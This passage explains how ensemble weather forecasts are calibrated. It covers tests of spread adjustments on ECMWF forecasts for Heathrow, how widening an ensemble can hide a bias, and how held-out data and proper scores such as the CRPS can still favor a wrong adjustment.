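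Jewson, Brix and Ziehmann tested the line on a year of ECMWF's 51-member forecasts for London Heathrow. The average spread was too small by a factor of about 4 for the first day, 2 for the second and 1.2 after that. Beyond the first day or so, the spread also varied too much from case to case. Before the adjustment, it varied by 20 to 55 percent of its average, depending on lead time, and afterwards by 5 to 20 percent.

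*Moment based methods for ensemble assessment and calibration* used the same forecasts to compare four ways of setting the uncertainty, judged by the probability they gave to the observed temperatures:

- The original spread did worse than a constant uncertainty at every lead time. One and two days ahead, it did worse than ignoring the forecast and using the climate record.
- The multiplier did much worse than a constant uncertainty one day ahead, and slightly worse at most other lead times.
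- The line did slightly better than a constant uncertainty when tested on the year used to fit it. When fitted on one half of the year and tested on the other, it did no better.

We should expect about this small a gain when the spread varies so little. If the true uncertainty varies by 10 percent, a forecaster who knows it exactly typically gives the outcome a probability density about 1 percent higher than one who assumes constant uncertainty. If it varies by 20 percent, the gain is about 4 percent. Six months of forecasts for one airport can easily be too few to detect gains of this size, so the test does not show that the spread was useless.

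Day-to-day changes in uncertainty may matter more for extremes. If the usual uncertainty is 3 degrees and today's is 3.6, the chance of a temperature more than 9 degrees above the forecast rises from 0.13 to 0.62 percent.

In *Probabilistic temperature forecasting*, a 2004 summary of this research, Jewson reports a far larger improvement from letting the adjustment vary with the season, mainly because the bias also varied with the season. Jewson recommends a seasonal regression that leaves out the spread.

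Later work generally agrees that the average level of spread matters more than its daily changes. Walt and colleagues widened Xaurora's ensemble by factors that did not change from day to day, and its CRPS for temperature near the ground improved by up to 15 percent at short lead times. Because the factors were fixed, this gain came from correcting a general shortage of spread.

Changes in spread from case to case can affect common scores such as the CRPS. In the earlier example of calm and stormy days, using the right spread each day instead of a constant one improved the expected CRPS from 1.21 to 1.13. This example shows that the stronger claim in *Ensemble forecasting: A foray of dynamics into the realm of statistics* (Feng, Toth and colleagues, 2024), that these changes have no effect on such scores, is wrong in general.

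They also point out that spread explains only about 10 percent of the day-to-day variation in the size of the error, but even a perfect ensemble would explain no more than that if its spread varied by 26 percent. Their stronger argument is that spread and error may be related partly because both depend on how unusual the forecast weather is. If so, a formula based on the forecast itself could replace some of the information in the spread, as the rainfall formula did for the Brahmaputra.

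### Widening an ensemble for the wrong reason

All these adjustments treat a gap between spread and error as a fault in the spread. *An ensemble of data-driven weather prediction models for operational sub-seasonal forecasting* (2024) reports a case in which bias caused most of the gap. ECMWF's ensemble had a spread-skill ratio of about 0.9 in forecasts several weeks ahead, and correcting the bias raised it to nearly 1. Multiplying the spread by 1.1 would have produced almost the same ratio but left the bias in place.

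The same study combined ECMWF's ensemble with several machine-learned models. This raised the ratio to 1.1 in the first week, further from the target than the bias-corrected ensemble's ratio. The CRPS still improved slightly at all lead times, so a developer who judged the forecasts only by the ratio would have rejected the better one.

Dirkson and Buehner show how widening an ensemble can make an existing fault worse. They return to the earlier ensemble, which looks underdispersed but needs only to have every member's departure from normal halved. They instead add random noise to every member until spread matches error, as the diagnosis of underdispersion suggests, and the rank histogram also becomes flat.

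The widened ensemble passes both tests with a spread of 1.0, more than three times the 0.32 that the repaired ensemble would need. Widening also raises the variance of a single member over many days from 4 to 4.6, when it should be 1. The ensemble's average probability for an event that happens 5 percent of the time rises from 21 to 22 percent.

Dirkson and Buehner then varied the faults systematically. Whenever an unbiased ensemble's spread exceeded its error, the right calibration reduced the spread. When spread was smaller than error, the right calibration could either increase or reduce the spread. A spread smaller than the error is therefore the more ambiguous result, and it is also the more common one in weather forecasting.

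The method used to find the right calibration multiplies the ensemble mean by one factor and the members' distances from the mean by another. The two factors are chosen together so that each member varies as much as the truth and the spread equals the error. In the example, both factors are 0.5.

### Can held-out data and a proper score prevent this?

A natural reply to Dirkson and Buehner is that careful developers fit the adjustment on some cases, test it on held-out cases, and judge it by a proper score such as the CRPS, rather than tuning it to the diagram.

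Held-out data are essential, because an adjusted diagram drawn from the cases used for fitting has the right slope and ratio by construction. At Heathrow, they showed that the line's small advantage was unreliable. They protect less well against changes over time. The numbers fitted to the two halves of that year differed by more than the estimated sampling error, perhaps because of the seasons or because ECMWF had altered its system, and held-out cases from the same months would not have revealed the difference.

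A proper score can rank only the adjustments that a developer tries. In Dirkson and Buehner's example, widening the ensemble lowers the expected CRPS from 0.59 to 0.56, so the score would favor the wrong repair, on new data as well as old. Halving the departures would lower the expected CRPS to 0.18. Nonhomogeneous regression would produce this solution, with $\beta$ set to 0.5 and the variance to 0.1, because it adjusts the mean too. The safeguard works here only if the developer allows the mean to change.

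Adjusting the spread can also make the score unreliable. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (Roberts, 2026) examines the fair CRPS, which assumes that members are independent draws. An adjustment that moves each member relative to the ensemble mean breaks this assumption because it makes each adjusted member depend on all the others.

Roberts calculated what happens when a developer applies such an adjustment to an ensemble that is already perfectly reliable. The setting that minimises the fair CRPS stretches the members too far apart. From Roberts's formulas, the resulting spread-skill ratio for $M$ members is

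$$\sqrt{\frac{M(M+1)}{(M-1)(M-2)}}$$

This is 1.24 with ten members and 1.04 with fifty. Held-out data would not help, because the score improves on new cases too. The ordinary CRPS keeps the ratio at 1 but makes the members vary too little from day to day. Neither problem arises when the developer scores a full normal distribution, as in nonhomogeneous regression, because there are no members to stretch.

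Roberts found the same weakness in PoET, a neural network that shares information between ensemble members. An alternative network, which processes each member separately and combines information across lead times instead, kept or improved reliability whether Roberts trained it with 3 or 9 members and applied it to 9 or 100.

Ensemble size also matters for the simple line, because developers often fit adjustments on small ensembles of past forecasts and apply them to larger ones. In the earlier table of expected slopes, a reliable ensemble whose true variance varies by 30 percent has a slope of 0.27 with ten members and 0.67 with fifty. A line fitted on the ten-member ensemble would shrink the variation in the fifty-member one too much, and the adjusted diagram would have a slope of about 2.5. Testing the adjustment on held-out forecasts with the full number of members would reveal the error.
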